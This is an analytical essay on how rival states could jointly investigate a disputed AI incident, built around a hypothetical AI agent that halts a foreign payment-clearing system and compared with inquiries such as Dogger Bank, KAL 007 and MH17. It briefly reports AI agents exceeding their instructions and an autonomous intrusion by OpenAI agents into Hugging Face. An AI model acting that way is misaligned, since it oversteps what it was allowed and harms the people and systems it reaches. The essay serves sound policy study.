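# How rival states could jointly investigate a serious AI incident they dispute

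## What an investigation of a disputed AI incident has to settle

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. When the system runs in one country and the harm falls in another, the two governments may disagree about what happened, what caused it and whether anyone ordered it. A joint investigation is one that both governments take part in, or whose mandate and access both accept. For more than a century, states have attempted inquiries into politically charged incidents such as damaged ships, downed aircraft and chemical attacks. Those attempts are the best available guide to how rivals might investigate an AI system.

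In a hypothetical case, a company in State A runs an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers with little human direction. Customers use it to maintain banking software. The agent, or someone using its credentials, sends commands to State B's payment-clearing system, the central computers through which B's banks settle what they owe one another. The system stops, and wages do not arrive for two days. State A's government says the agent acted without orders, but State B's government, which has quarrelled with A for years, suspects an attack.

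The evidence is on both sides of the border. B has the damaged computers and their records of incoming traffic. The company has the agent's activity logs, the instructions its staff gave the agent, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and are needed to run it again. A's government decides whether foreigners may see any of the company's evidence, and only that government knows what its security services were doing that week.

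Specialists in the United States and China worry about cases of this kind. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported on proposals from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by an intruder, and that the affected country might struggle to tell whether the system's actions were accidental or ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted both governments to protect infrastructure, including finance.

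### Three questions

An investigation of the clearing failure would have to answer three questions.

1. What happened technically? Investigators need to know which commands reached the clearing system, in what order, and why they stopped it.
2. Which system, operator or intruder caused it? The agent may have carried out a legitimate task badly. An employee may have told it to do harm. A thief, or a third state, may have taken it over.
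3. What part did a state play? A's government may have ordered the operation, known of it and kept quiet, or failed to prevent it. It may also have had nothing to do with it.

B can work out much of the technical sequence from its own computers, but identifying the culprit is harder without the company's logs and staff. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the victim could at first attribute the break-in only to an "external AI agent", according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Any proof of an order from A's government is probably in A's own files or its officials' memories.

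*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates three kinds of attribution for cyber operations: technical (which state's system acted), operational (who deployed it) and command (who commanded the deployment). It stresses that a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. One of its examples is NotPetya, destructive malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. The paper regards technical attribution to Russia as resolved because several independent markers in a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers converge: a reused routine for stealing credentials, reused disk-wiping code, and infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier intrusion. Yet no public record documents who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. The technical case is also strong for Stuxnet,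 the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, but no public document names the unit or commander that launched it.

Their scheme starts one step later than an AI inquiry must. Technical attribution, as they define it, concerns whose system acted, but in the clearing case B may not yet know whether the failure had an outside cause. Tracing the failure to a government server in A would not settle much either. The Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations that Malik and colleagues quote, treats an operation's origin in government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" against that state.

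### A state's own act and its failure to take care

Attribution, in the sense of a finding about who or what caused an event, is a matter of fact. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, and a state can bear it for harm that someone else caused. (International lawyers also use "attribution" for something narrower, the rule that decides when conduct counts as a state's own.)

The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) set out the general rules. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of a state organ, such as an army unit or a ministry, always counts as the state's own, even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. The conduct of private people counts only if they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or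 if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

Control is a demanding test. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the US-backed contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held that general dependence and support did not make all the rebels' conduct attributable to the United States. An international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", though the International Law Commission observed that the tribunal was dealing with individual guilt, not state responsibility. Subsidies and government contracts for the company in State A would therefore not be enough to make the agent's commands an act of State A.

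The strength of A's defence that "the agent acted without orders" therefore depends on who ran the agent. It almost fully answers the charge that A attacked B if a private company ran the agent, but hardly answers it at all if A's military did. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* holds that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. That seems right for the company's agent but too broad as a general rule. Malik and colleagues argue more convincingly that if a state's cyber command fields an AI system, the system's conduct is attributable to the state, whoever or whatever executed the action.

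That leaves the possibility that A did nothing itself but failed to protect B. The leading precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, decided in 1949. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and forty-five officers and sailors died. The Court established that the mines came from a recently laid minefield, but never established who had laid it. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had done so at Albania's request or with its acquiescence, but the Court found the collusion unproved and the origin of the mines "a matter for conjecture". It still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because the minelaying could not have happened without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned nobody.

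The judges inferred that knowledge from circumstances. Albania had been watching its waters closely, and once it knew of the minefield, it protested against the British fleet but not against the mines. Naval experts appointed by the Court investigated at the site and reported that the minelayers needed at least two hours close to the shore, so coastguards keeping a normal lookout must have noticed them. The Court reasoned that a victim state may rely more freely on inference, because another state's exclusive control of its territory may prevent the victim from getting direct proof. Britain still had the burden of proof.

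*Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (Institute for International Law and Justice, 2016) reprints the ruling's underlying principle that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania's counsel had conceded that his government would be responsible if it had learned of the minelaying in time to warn shipping, so the dispute was over whether it knew.

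For the clearing system, a finding on this model would require proof that A's authorities knew of the danger in time to warn B, but not proof of an order or a named culprit. Since an agent can do its damage in seconds, the relevant knowledge would probably predate the incident. It might come, for instance, from a regulator's file on earlier occasions when the same agent had strayed into other people's networks.

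It is less settled whether A also had to look for such dangers. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when allowing companies to develop and deploy AI agents, and this duty would cover malfunction as well as misuse. But according to the same article, state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable. Under such a duty, B would have to show what a careful government would have known and done, rather than what A's officials actually knew.

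A state may respond to another state's wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. According to the cyber law handbook of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act of its own, even if its attribution was reasonable on the information it had. International law does not oblige it to publish that information, so B would bear the legal risk of a mistake but would not have to show outsiders the evidence that might reveal it.

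### Access, custody and proof

Access rules set the terms on which investigators may reach sites, people, records, devices and samples. The host state is the state that controls the place, people or records they need. In the clearing case, A is the host for the company's logs and B is the host for the damaged computers, so each controls evidence the other wants.

In 1946, three weeks after the explosions, Britain's navy swept the channel without waiting for agreed terms and against Albania's express wishes, cutting twenty-two moored mines. Britain said it feared that the minelayers or the Albanian authorities would remove them. The International Court of Justice rejected this justification and declared unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, but it still found that mines from the field discovered in that sweep had caused the explosions. An inquiry into an AI incident might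 also face useful evidence that was collected unlawfully, for example if B's intelligence service broke into the company's servers to copy the logs before anyone could delete them.

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence at each moment. In its guidance for commissions of inquiry, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) calls for strong documentation of how investigators handle, transport and store any object they collect. Such a record guards only against tampering after collection. If the company deleted ten lines from the agent's log before handing it over, even a flawless chain of custody would not reveal the deletion. This is one reason to seek the corroboration that OHCHR recommends, ideally from two further independent and reliable sources. Corroboration could be hard to get when one company made the agent, ran it and kept the only log.

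The standard of proof is how sure investigators must be before they state a finding. The usual scale has four levels, listed below with evidence that might support the finding "the company's agent stopped the clearing system".

| Standard | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable and consistent information would lead a prudent person to believe it | B's traffic records lead to the company's servers, and two bank technicians separately describe the same sequence |
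| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | The company's log also places the agent on the system at that hour; a thief with its credentials is possible but less likely |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is highly probable | Logs from both countries match command by command, and a search of the company's network turns up no intruder |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | Investigators also rerun the agent on a copy of the system, see it issue the same commands, and rule out forged logs |

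Commissions of inquiry do not use the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, because they do not establish guilt as courts do. OHCHR found that they most commonly adopt reasonable grounds or reasonable suspicion, as the commission on Syria did, and less often the balance of probabilities, as the one on Libya did in 2011. These labels are imprecise. OHCHR lists the 2010 inquiry into Israel's interception of an aid flotilla under balance of probabilities, though the inquiry's members wrote that they had to have "felt sure of their conclusions".

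The standard of proof may also depend on what evidence a commission can see. If A kept investigators away from the company, they could lower the standard and publish, or keep it high and say little about who was to blame. One inquiry may also need more certainty for some findings than for others. In *Corfu Channel* the Court required greater certainty for the charge of collusion because the charge was exceptionally grave, but it was willing to infer knowledge. Investigators would presumably be similarly cautious about an accusation that A ordered an attack on B's banks.

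### When a finding is credible

Investigators can meet a high standard of proof without persuading any of the parties that matter. A finding can be credible in three senses: the accused state accepts it or acts on it, third states or courts rely on it, or later evidence confirms it.

The accused state can accept a finding, and third states can rely on it, even though it is false. Suppose a joint panel concludes that the agent malfunctioned. A, the accused state, accepts the report, the company pays compensation, and other governments reopen their networks to the company's products. Five years later, a former official produces the written order to attack, which shows that the panel's finding was false.

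In the NotPetya case, by contrast, Russia denied involvement, so other states relied on a finding that the accused rejected. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, and the United States also brought charges in October 2020. Malik and colleagues count Stuxnet's US and Israeli origin as confirmed by later evidence, the 2013 disclosures of Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. Neither government has acknowledged authorising the operation in any published record.

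Acceptance by A, the accused state, is a weak test when the report clears it, because A would welcome that finding whether or not it was true. Better tests in that case are whether B drops the accusation and whether other states, with less at stake, also believe the report. A government may also accept only part of a finding. For example, A could agree on every command the agent sent but deny that any official knew about them.

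### Notification without investigation

Governments have begun to prepare for the first hours of a disputed AI incident, but not for the investigation that would have to follow. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later spoke of rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The two countries have not agreed to investigate incidents together.

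The two governments have little trust in each other. In the weeks before that agreement, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described American accusations of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from US systems, and Chinese accusations that Washington wanted a monopoly on the industry.

A warning is still useful. AsiaOne reported that Jiang proposed a military hotline because automated exchanges could escalate before people had time to intervene. One government could use the hotline to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the clearing case, a call from A within the hour might keep B from retaliating that night. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, and B would have no agreed way to check the claim.

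## Testimony before a panel chosen by both sides

In October 1904, Russian warships fired on British trawlers in the North Sea. Their admiral said that torpedo boats had been attacking him, but Britain had no agreed way to check its rival's explanation. The two governments put the dispute to five admirals, who heard witnesses from both sides in Paris and reported three months after the governments agreed to the inquiry.

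### The Dogger Bank inquiry

Russia was at war with Japan and was sending its Baltic Fleet around the world to fight. Choate (1905), the American ambassador in London, forwarded the commissioners' full report to Washington, and it appears in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*. The commissioners thought the trouble had perhaps begun with the transport ship *Kamchatka*, which was ten miles behind the squadron with engine damage. On the evening of 21 October it fired on a Swedish vessel and other unknown ships, and its commander then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking him on all sides. Vice-Admiral Rojdestvensky, who commanded the fleet, worked out that the torpedo boats might reach him at about one in the morning.

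At roughly that hour Rojdestvensky's lookouts saw a green rocket, which was a fishing signal, and then an unlit vessel that seemed to be heading for them. He opened fire. Another Russian division had already passed the same trawlers, turned a searchlight on them and sailed on without firing. In ten to twelve minutes Rojdestvensky's gunners killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler, damaged five more and hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*. The squadron did not stop to help.

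In *Churkin's promise*, published in The Conversation, the historian Jan Lemnitzer writes that British newspapers called for war and Britain threatened to stop the Russian fleet from leaving the Spanish port of Vigo. He credits the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, with devising the inquiry, while the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* credits France with suggesting it.

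The founding agreement, UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), gave Britain and Russia one senior naval officer each on the commission, and France and the United States would each choose another. Those four would pick a fifth, or the emperor of Austria-Hungary would if they could not agree. Bush Advocate's *Britain and Russia* (1904) reported that the emperor chose Admiral von Spaun of his own navy. Officers from outside the dispute then held three of the five votes, and a majority could decide any question. Each government also appointed a legal assessor to advise the commissioners and an agent to take part in their work. The commissioners set their own procedure, and all of them had to sign the report, including any who had been outvoted.

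The access rules were weak because both governments promised only to give the commission what it needed "to the utmost extent which they may find possible". Russia still sent four officers to testify.

Negotiators struggled most over blame. Britain wanted the commission to say who was responsible and how much blame they deserved, and Russia tried to back out of this. After several days of crisis, according to Evening Post (1904), the two sides extended the clause to cover people of any nationality. The new wording no longer presumed that Russians were guilty, and Russia could still hope that the admirals would blame the Japanese. In the clearing case, a mandate to find out who sent the commands, whatever their country, would spare State A the humiliation of being presumed guilty.

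United Press Association's *North Sea Commission* reported that both sides kept to their original stories when the hearings opened in January 1905. Lemnitzer compares the hearings to a criminal trial, with British and Russian representatives cross-examining each other's witnesses and technical experts in front of the world's press. Hull fishermen travelled to Paris to testify, as did Roger Keyes of British naval intelligence, whose papers on the inquiry are catalogued in Archives Hub's *Keyes Papers*. The Spectator (1905) summarised the closing arguments. Britain maintained that no torpedo boat had been there and that the Russian officers had lost control of the firing. Russia replied that its officers had done their military duty and deserved no blame.

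The commissioners recorded which of their findings were unanimous.

| Finding | Support |
|---|---|
| The fishing fleet committed no hostile act | All five |
| No torpedo boats were among the trawlers or near them, so opening fire was not justifiable | Majority |
| Responsibility for the firing lay with Rojdestvensky | Majority |
| The firing to starboard went on longer than necessary | Majority |
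| Rojdestvensky did everything he could to protect vessels he recognised as trawlers | All five |
| He was uncertain enough of the danger to justify sailing on | All five |
| It was regrettable that he did not tell nearby authorities that the trawlers needed help | Majority |

The report gives one sentence to the dissent of Russia's commissioner, Admiral Dubasov, who was convinced that suspicious vessels approaching with hostile intent had provoked the fire. The majority could not say for certain what the Russians had been shooting at, but the hits on the *Aurora* led them to suppose that the flagship had mistaken that ship for an enemy. Lemnitzer's summary is firmer than the report on this point and uses the word "negligent", which the report does not.

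The report's last paragraph said that nothing in the findings discredited the military qualities or the humanity of the admiral or his men. That is hard to reconcile with holding him responsible for unjustifiable gunfire, but it gave Russia a favorable statement to present at home. The Spectator (1905) still thought the conclusion was completely just. Russia accepted the report and paid £65,000. The payment alone proves little, because Russia had promised compensation before the commission met. Accepting the report was a larger concession, since Russia had maintained throughout that torpedo boats were there.

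### What the Hague Conventions provide

The legal rules for such an inquiry were only five years old. After the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in 1898, separate Spanish and American boards reached different conclusions about the cause. The Hague peace conference of 1899 responded with six articles on international commissions of inquiry.

Under those articles, the disputing states can create a commission only by special agreement, which defines the facts to be examined and the commissioners' powers. Unless the states arrange otherwise, each appoints two members and those four choose a fifth. The commissioners must hear both sides. Their report may state only facts, and each government remains free to decide what to do about it. The articles recommend commissions for disputes that involve neither honour nor vital interests, a restriction that would have ruled out the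 Dogger Bank inquiry if Britain and Russia had applied it strictly.

They also went beyond the facts when they asked about blame. In the article *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016), Lemnitzer argues from this that people who see commissions of inquiry as purely fact-finding bodies misunderstand the Hague tradition. He is right that the 1905 commission could assign blame, but he also credits it with authority over punishment, which the declaration never mentions. His argument is weaker when applied to the wider tradition. By his own account, Russia tried to lift the facts-only restriction at the second Hague conference in 1907, and the other delegations stopped it because they feared laying the groundwork for an international criminal court.

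The 1907 Convention kept the restriction and added detailed procedure. Commissioners decide by majority, and the report stands even if a member refuses to sign. By default, each state appoints two members, only one of whom may be its own national. Sittings are private unless the commission opens them with both states' consent. Lawyers must put their questions to witnesses through the president, so the default procedure lacks the open cross-examination that Lemnitzer admires in the Paris hearings.

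States have seldom used these procedures. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists four reports, from 1905, 1918, 1922 and 1962, and omits at least one more, from a Franco-Italian inquiry of 1912. Lemnitzer counts only a handful of inquiries on the Dogger Bank model since 1905, all into attacks on civilian vessels. He attributes this to the delegates' fear of a criminal court. *Commissions of Inquiry and the Jus ad Bellum* places the Hague-style inquiries beside the League of Nations inquiry into Japan's 1931 military action in Manchuria. This suggests another explanation, that states had less need to negotiate an inquiry from scratch once standing international bodies could launch them. The need for consent is probably a large part of the answer too, because both governments must agree after the incident, when the one that knows it is at fault has the best reason to refuse.

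### Red Crusader: neutral members only

Denmark and Britain agreed to a jointly chosen panel in November 1961. That May, a Danish fisheries patrol ship, the *Niels Ebbesen*, had arrested the Scottish trawler *Red Crusader* off the Faroe Islands and put a lieutenant and a corporal aboard. The skipper at first followed the patrol ship towards port. Then he locked up the two Danes and fled, and the Danish captain fired on the trawler.

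Neither state had a member on the commission. Its members were Charles de Visscher, a Belgian law professor, who was president; the French foreign ministry's legal adviser; and the Dutch inspector-general of shipping (Hansard, 1962). The proceedings were private, and the two governments argued their cases through agents and counsel. They exchanged written pleadings before an oral hearing where each could call witnesses (Hansard, 1961).

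The commissioners reported four months after the governments' agreement and found fault with both sides. *The Red Crusader Incident*, from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, summarises their findings. Radar distances and bearings placed the trawler inside the agreed fishing limit for fourteen minutes. Its gear was not stowed during that time, but nothing proved that it had fished. The skipper had violated his arrest by escaping, but this did not justify the Danish captain's gunfire, because the captain should have tried other means first. Denmark also accused British naval officers of interfering, but the commission called their conduct "impeccable".

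The two governments had promised in advance to treat the findings as final, although the Hague rules do not require this. The British minister accepted them as final within days of publication (Hansard, 1962). The governments then settled by dropping all claims and charges against each other, while each kept its own view of the law. The skipper could enter Danish waters again without fear of arrest, and the trawler's owners gave up their claim for compensation.

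A commission can satisfy both states even if neither has a member on it. But Denmark and Britain were NATO allies arguing over one trawler, and radar evidence had settled part of the dispute. Rival states might trust three outsiders less readily.

### The Gaza flotilla: two inquiries, each missing something

On 31 May 2010, Israeli forces boarded six ships 72 nautical miles from land. The ships were carrying activists and aid towards Gaza. Nine passengers died on one of them, the *Mavi Marmara*, and relations between Turkey and Israel deteriorated badly. The UN Secretary-General set up a four-member panel: Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as chair; Álvaro Uribe, a former president of Colombia, as vice-chair; Joseph Ciechanover for Israel; and Süleyman Özdem Sanberk for Turkey.

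The panel's job was to review Turkey's and Israel's own investigations, establish the facts and recommend how to avoid a repetition. It could not summon witnesses, and could approach them only through a contact person named by each government. *Report of the Secretary-General's Panel of Inquiry* (Palmer, Uribe and colleagues, 2011) drew on statements from 93 people in the Turkish file and excerpts from soldiers' statements in the Israeli one, but the panel heard none of these witnesses in person. It conceded that it could make no definitive findings of fact or law. The four members could not agree, so the chair and vice-chair adopted the report on their own, as the panel's rules allowed.

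The report found that Israel's naval blockade of Gaza was a legitimate security measure that complied with international law, and that the flotilla had acted recklessly in trying to breach it. Passengers had put up organised and violent resistance, but Israel's decision to board with such force, so far from the blockade zone and without a final warning, was "excessive and unreasonable". Israel had not satisfactorily explained any of the nine deaths, although forensic evidence showed that most of the dead had been shot several times, including in the back, or at close range. Passengers had also been significantly mistreated in custody. The panel recommended that Israel make a statement of regret and pay the victims and their families, and that the two states resume full diplomatic relations.

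Ciechanover joined in adopting the report but rejected its criticism of the boarding, the soldiers and the treatment of detainees. Sanberk dissociated himself from the findings on the blockade, the flotilla's recklessness, the two states' intentions and the passengers' violence. Neither man objected to the panel's findings that the events should never have happened as they did and that the flotilla was a non-governmental venture, but at least one objected to each of the other seven.

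Dawn (2011) reported that, a day after extracts of the unpublished report leaked, Turkey expelled Israel's ambassador and suspended military ties, and President Abdullah Gül called the report "null and void". Turkey also said it would take the blockade to the International Court of Justice, according to Bianet. Israel indicated that it would accept most of the findings. It repeated its regret over the deaths but refused to apologise, The Independent reported.

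A separate UN mission had already reached a different view of the blockade. Its mandate, quoted in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the international fact-finding mission*, was to investigate violations of international law "resulting from the Israeli attacks". That wording assumed violations had occurred, which the mission was supposed to determine. Russia had negotiated for days in 1904 to remove a similar assumption. Israel declined to cooperate. According to the United Nations' *Israeli Action Against Gaza Flotilla "Unlawful"*, the mission interviewed more than 100 witnesses in Geneva, London, Istanbul and Amman and concluded that Israel had acted unlawfully. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed its conclusions, while the United States called the report unbalanced and unsubstantiated, according to the United Nations' *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue on Report of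 Fact-Finding Mission* (2010).

The mission found the blockade illegal, but the panel found it lawful. Truthout's *Why the Palmer Report Deserves No Deference* (2011), an opinion piece, noted that five UN human rights experts agreed with the mission within weeks of the panel's report. A government could therefore quote whichever UN document supported its position.

### Why Russia accepted and Turkey refused

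Russia needed to settle the dispute. It was already losing one war and could not risk another, least of all against Britain, which had the world's strongest navy. It had already apologised and offered money, and the report required little more. Turkey, by contrast, had been demanding an apology from Israel for over a year, but the panel recommended only a statement of regret. Israel did apologise in 2013, and in 2016 the two countries agreed on compensation and restored full relations. The evidence about the raid had not changed by then, so politics had delayed the settlement more than any flaw in the inquiry had.

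Still, the mandates probably mattered. The admirals had to judge one night's gunfire, and Russia could admit a past mistake. Palmer and Uribe said they had not been asked to decide legal questions, yet they judged a blockade that was still in force and that Turkey refused to recognise. Turkey would have had to give up a current policy to accept their report. An AI inquiry could face the same problem if its members went beyond the commands that stopped B's banks and ruled on whether A may license such agents at all.

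The witnesses' contribution is harder to judge. Weeks of testimony in Paris did not persuade Dubasov, and a hundred interviews did not reconcile Israel to the Human Rights Council's mission. But cross-examination could give the three outside admirals a reason to prefer one account without having to trust either government. Palmer and Uribe, by contrast, had two contradictory national reports and no chance to question the people behind them.

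The outsiders could overrule the parties in both cases, so how they got their seats may explain more than how many of them there were. Britain and Russia had agreed on which countries would supply the other admirals, including France, Russia's ally. The Secretary-General created the flotilla panel, and critics objected to its membership. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington, criticized the panel as unusually small and Uribe as a notorious abuser of human rights.

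The 1905 inquiry may have succeeded for reasons other than its format. Britain had threatened to use force. One of the two accounts was also wrong, and shell holes in a Russian cruiser pointed to friendly fire, whereas much of the 2011 dispute was about law and proportionality, which no witness could have settled. The comparison also depends on whose acceptance counts. Israel, the accused state in 2011, accepted most of the report. This was easy to do because the report had cleared it on the blockade, but if the accused state's acceptance is what counts, the panel did not fail completely.

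In both inquiries, the disputing states' appointees predictably defended their own side, so their concessions are better evidence of what happened than their dissents. Dubasov, a Russian admiral, agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile, although Rojdestvensky had accused them of complicity with the torpedo boats. Dubasov's signature made that finding harder to dispute. Neither Ciechanover nor Sanberk made a comparable concession. If State A's own appointee signed a finding that the company's agent had stopped B's payments, B would have little need for the other members' signatures.

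## Machine recordings: investigations of aircraft shot down

Large airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores flight data such as heading and altitude, and the other stores cockpit sounds. When a military shoots down an airliner, investigators can use the recorders to study the last minutes without relying on either government's witnesses. Nearly all governments have also accepted a procedure for the inquiry in advance, so they do not have to invent one the way Britain and Russia did in 1904.

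### The rules in Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out how states investigate air crashes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex, and the current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). The state where the aircraft crashed must notify the other states concerned, protect the wreckage and open an inquiry. The other states have rights that depend on their connection to the flight.

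| State | Role |
|---|---|
| Where the crash happened | Leads the inquiry, or delegates it to another state by agreement |
| Where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed or manufactured | May send an accredited representative with full rights |
| Supplied information, facilities or experts at the lead state's request | May send an accredited representative, whose role the lead state can limit |
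| Lost citizens in the crash | May send an expert to visit the scene, see facts cleared for release and receive the final report |

Accredited representatives are normally professional accident investigators. They may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence, attend the reading of the recorders and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must share what they know and disclose nothing without the lead state's consent.

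The lead state must have the recorders read without delay. If it has no suitable laboratory, it should use another country's, considering the laboratory's capability, speed and location. ICAO advises reading both recorders in the same place, because each helps to validate the other. It also advises against opening, powering up or copying them beforehand. If prosecutors also want the recordings, a court official can carry them to the laboratory to keep custody.

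Before publishing, the lead state sends a draft to the participating states, which usually have thirty days to comment. It must amend the report to reflect their comments or, if they prefer, append the comments. By contrast, the 1905 report on the Dogger Bank incident recorded Admiral Dubasov's dissent in one sentence.

The sole purpose of an investigation under the annex is to prevent further accidents. The annex forbids investigators to apportion blame and requires them to work separately from any court case. It also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, because people may stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used elsewhere. This separation probably helps governments too, since a state can take part without conceding anything about guilt.

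The rules are weaker when the lead state's own forces fired the missile. The annex requires an independent investigating authority, but ICAO has no inspectors to send if the authority is not independent. If the host state does not investigate, another state may ask to take over and may treat thirty days without a reply as consent. Under the annex, however, taking over does not guarantee it access to the site or the evidence.

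In the clearing case, Annex 13 would put State B in charge of the investigation because the payment system failed there. State A, as the operator's state, would be entitled to a representative. But the agent's log would stay with the company in A, whereas an airliner's recorders are usually found in the same country as its wreckage. Aviation has begun to face a similar problem with remotely piloted aircraft. The annex's 2024 edition covers certified ones from 26 November 2026, and the evidence open to investigators will then include the data link and the pilot's control station, which may be in another country.

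### Korean Air Lines 007: the same crash with and without recorders

On 31 August 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul and drifted steadily north of its route. More than five hours later, a Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government said the airliner had been spying.

ICAO sent investigators to the other countries involved, but the Soviet Union refused to receive them. It also concealed that its divers had recovered both flight recorders that autumn. Boris Yeltsin's government released memoranda in 1992 in which the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB had advised secrecy, partly because the recordings would help confirm that the fighters had never radioed the airliner.

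The first ICAO report, in December 1983, therefore relied on circumstantial evidence and calculation. It offered two explanations for the drift. The crew might have left the autopilot holding a compass heading when they thought it was following the inertial navigation system, which steers along a programmed route. Or they might have typed in a starting position that was off by ten degrees of longitude. NZPA-AP's *K.A.L. pilots made error* relayed a broadcaster's account that the inquiry considered the typing error probable. ICAO's technical commission found it hard to endorse either explanation, and Soviet delegates called the report biased. The ICAO Council still condemned the attack in March 1984, by twenty votes to two with nine abstentions.

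The uncertainty left room for other theories. Campbell (1985) argued in *What Really Happened to KE007* that the crew must have known they were off course.

In December 1992, Russia, the United States, Japan and South Korea jointly asked ICAO to complete its investigation. Russia handed over the original tapes in January, and specialists at the French accident investigation bureau read them in Paris with representatives of all four states present. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) followed in May.

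ICAO used the flight data tape to determine why the aircraft had drifted off course. The difference between magnetic and true north varies from place to place, so an aircraft following a programmed route slowly changes its magnetic heading. Flight 007 had held a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees from three minutes after take-off until the attack. ICAO concluded that the navigation system could not have been steering the aircraft, and that no pilot had been adjusting the heading by hand. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to the navigation system when they were already more than 7.5 nautical miles off the route, too far for the system to take over.

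| Question | 1983 report | 1993 report |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the aircraft drift? | Constant heading or a mistyped starting position | Constant heading |
| Did the crew know? | No evidence that they did | No evidence that they did; the cockpit was relaxed |
| Did the fighters try to warn the crew? | Impossible to assess fully without Soviet recordings | They made no radio call; ground control told the pilot to flash his lights and fire his cannon |
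| Did the crew notice the fighters? | Apparently not | No |
| What did Soviet commanders think the aircraft was? | An intelligence aircraft, which they did not try exhaustively to identify | An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft; they still had not tried exhaustively to identify it |

The 1993 report confirmed the main findings of 1983 but showed that the explanation reported in the news was wrong. It also contradicted the Soviet claim that the fighters had called the airliner on the emergency frequency. Even with the recorders, ICAO could not determine whether the aircraft was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit.

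ICAO learned what the Soviet commanders believed from other recordings that Russia had also released, of fighter pilots talking to ground controllers and of command centres talking to each other. These tapes showed that an air defence officer had suggested at 18:17, nine minutes before the missile struck, that the intruder might be a passenger aircraft. The airliner's own recorders could not have captured these conversations.

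The Soviet Union and then Russia had held the tapes for almost ten years, so their authenticity was a concern. Investigators examined them physically and compared them with other records, including air traffic control tapes from Anchorage and Tokyo that the United States and Japan had kept. ICAO found no contradictions, which a forger could have avoided only by matching recordings that other governments held.

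Russia helped pay for the second inquiry and did not contest its account, though this was easier for Yeltsin than it would have been for the Soviet leaders who had hidden the recorders.

### Malaysia Airlines MH17: one missile, five findings

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died. Most of them were Dutch, and Ukraine delegated the safety inquiry to the Netherlands. Over the next eleven years, five bodies reached findings on different questions.

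| Body | Question | Standard of proof | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board, 2015 | What destroyed the aircraft? | None prescribed | A Buk surface-to-air missile |
| Joint Investigation Team, 2014–2023 | Whom could prosecutors charge? | Enough evidence to prosecute | The launcher came from a Russian army brigade; four suspects |
| Hague District Court, 2022 | Did the four suspects commit murder? | Lawful and convincing evidence, the Dutch criminal standard | Three guilty, one acquitted |
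| ICAO Council, 2025 | Did Russia breach the Chicago Convention? | None set in its rules | Yes |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Did Russia violate human rights? | Beyond reasonable doubt, which strong and consistent inferences can satisfy | Yes, including the right to life |

#### The safety inquiry

Separatists gave the recorders to Malaysian officials, and British investigators read them in England. The flight was normal until both recordings stopped at 13:20 UTC. In the last fraction of a second, the cockpit microphones picked up a burst of noise. The noise reached each microphone at a slightly different moment, which let investigators place the explosion outside the aircraft, above and to the left of the cockpit.

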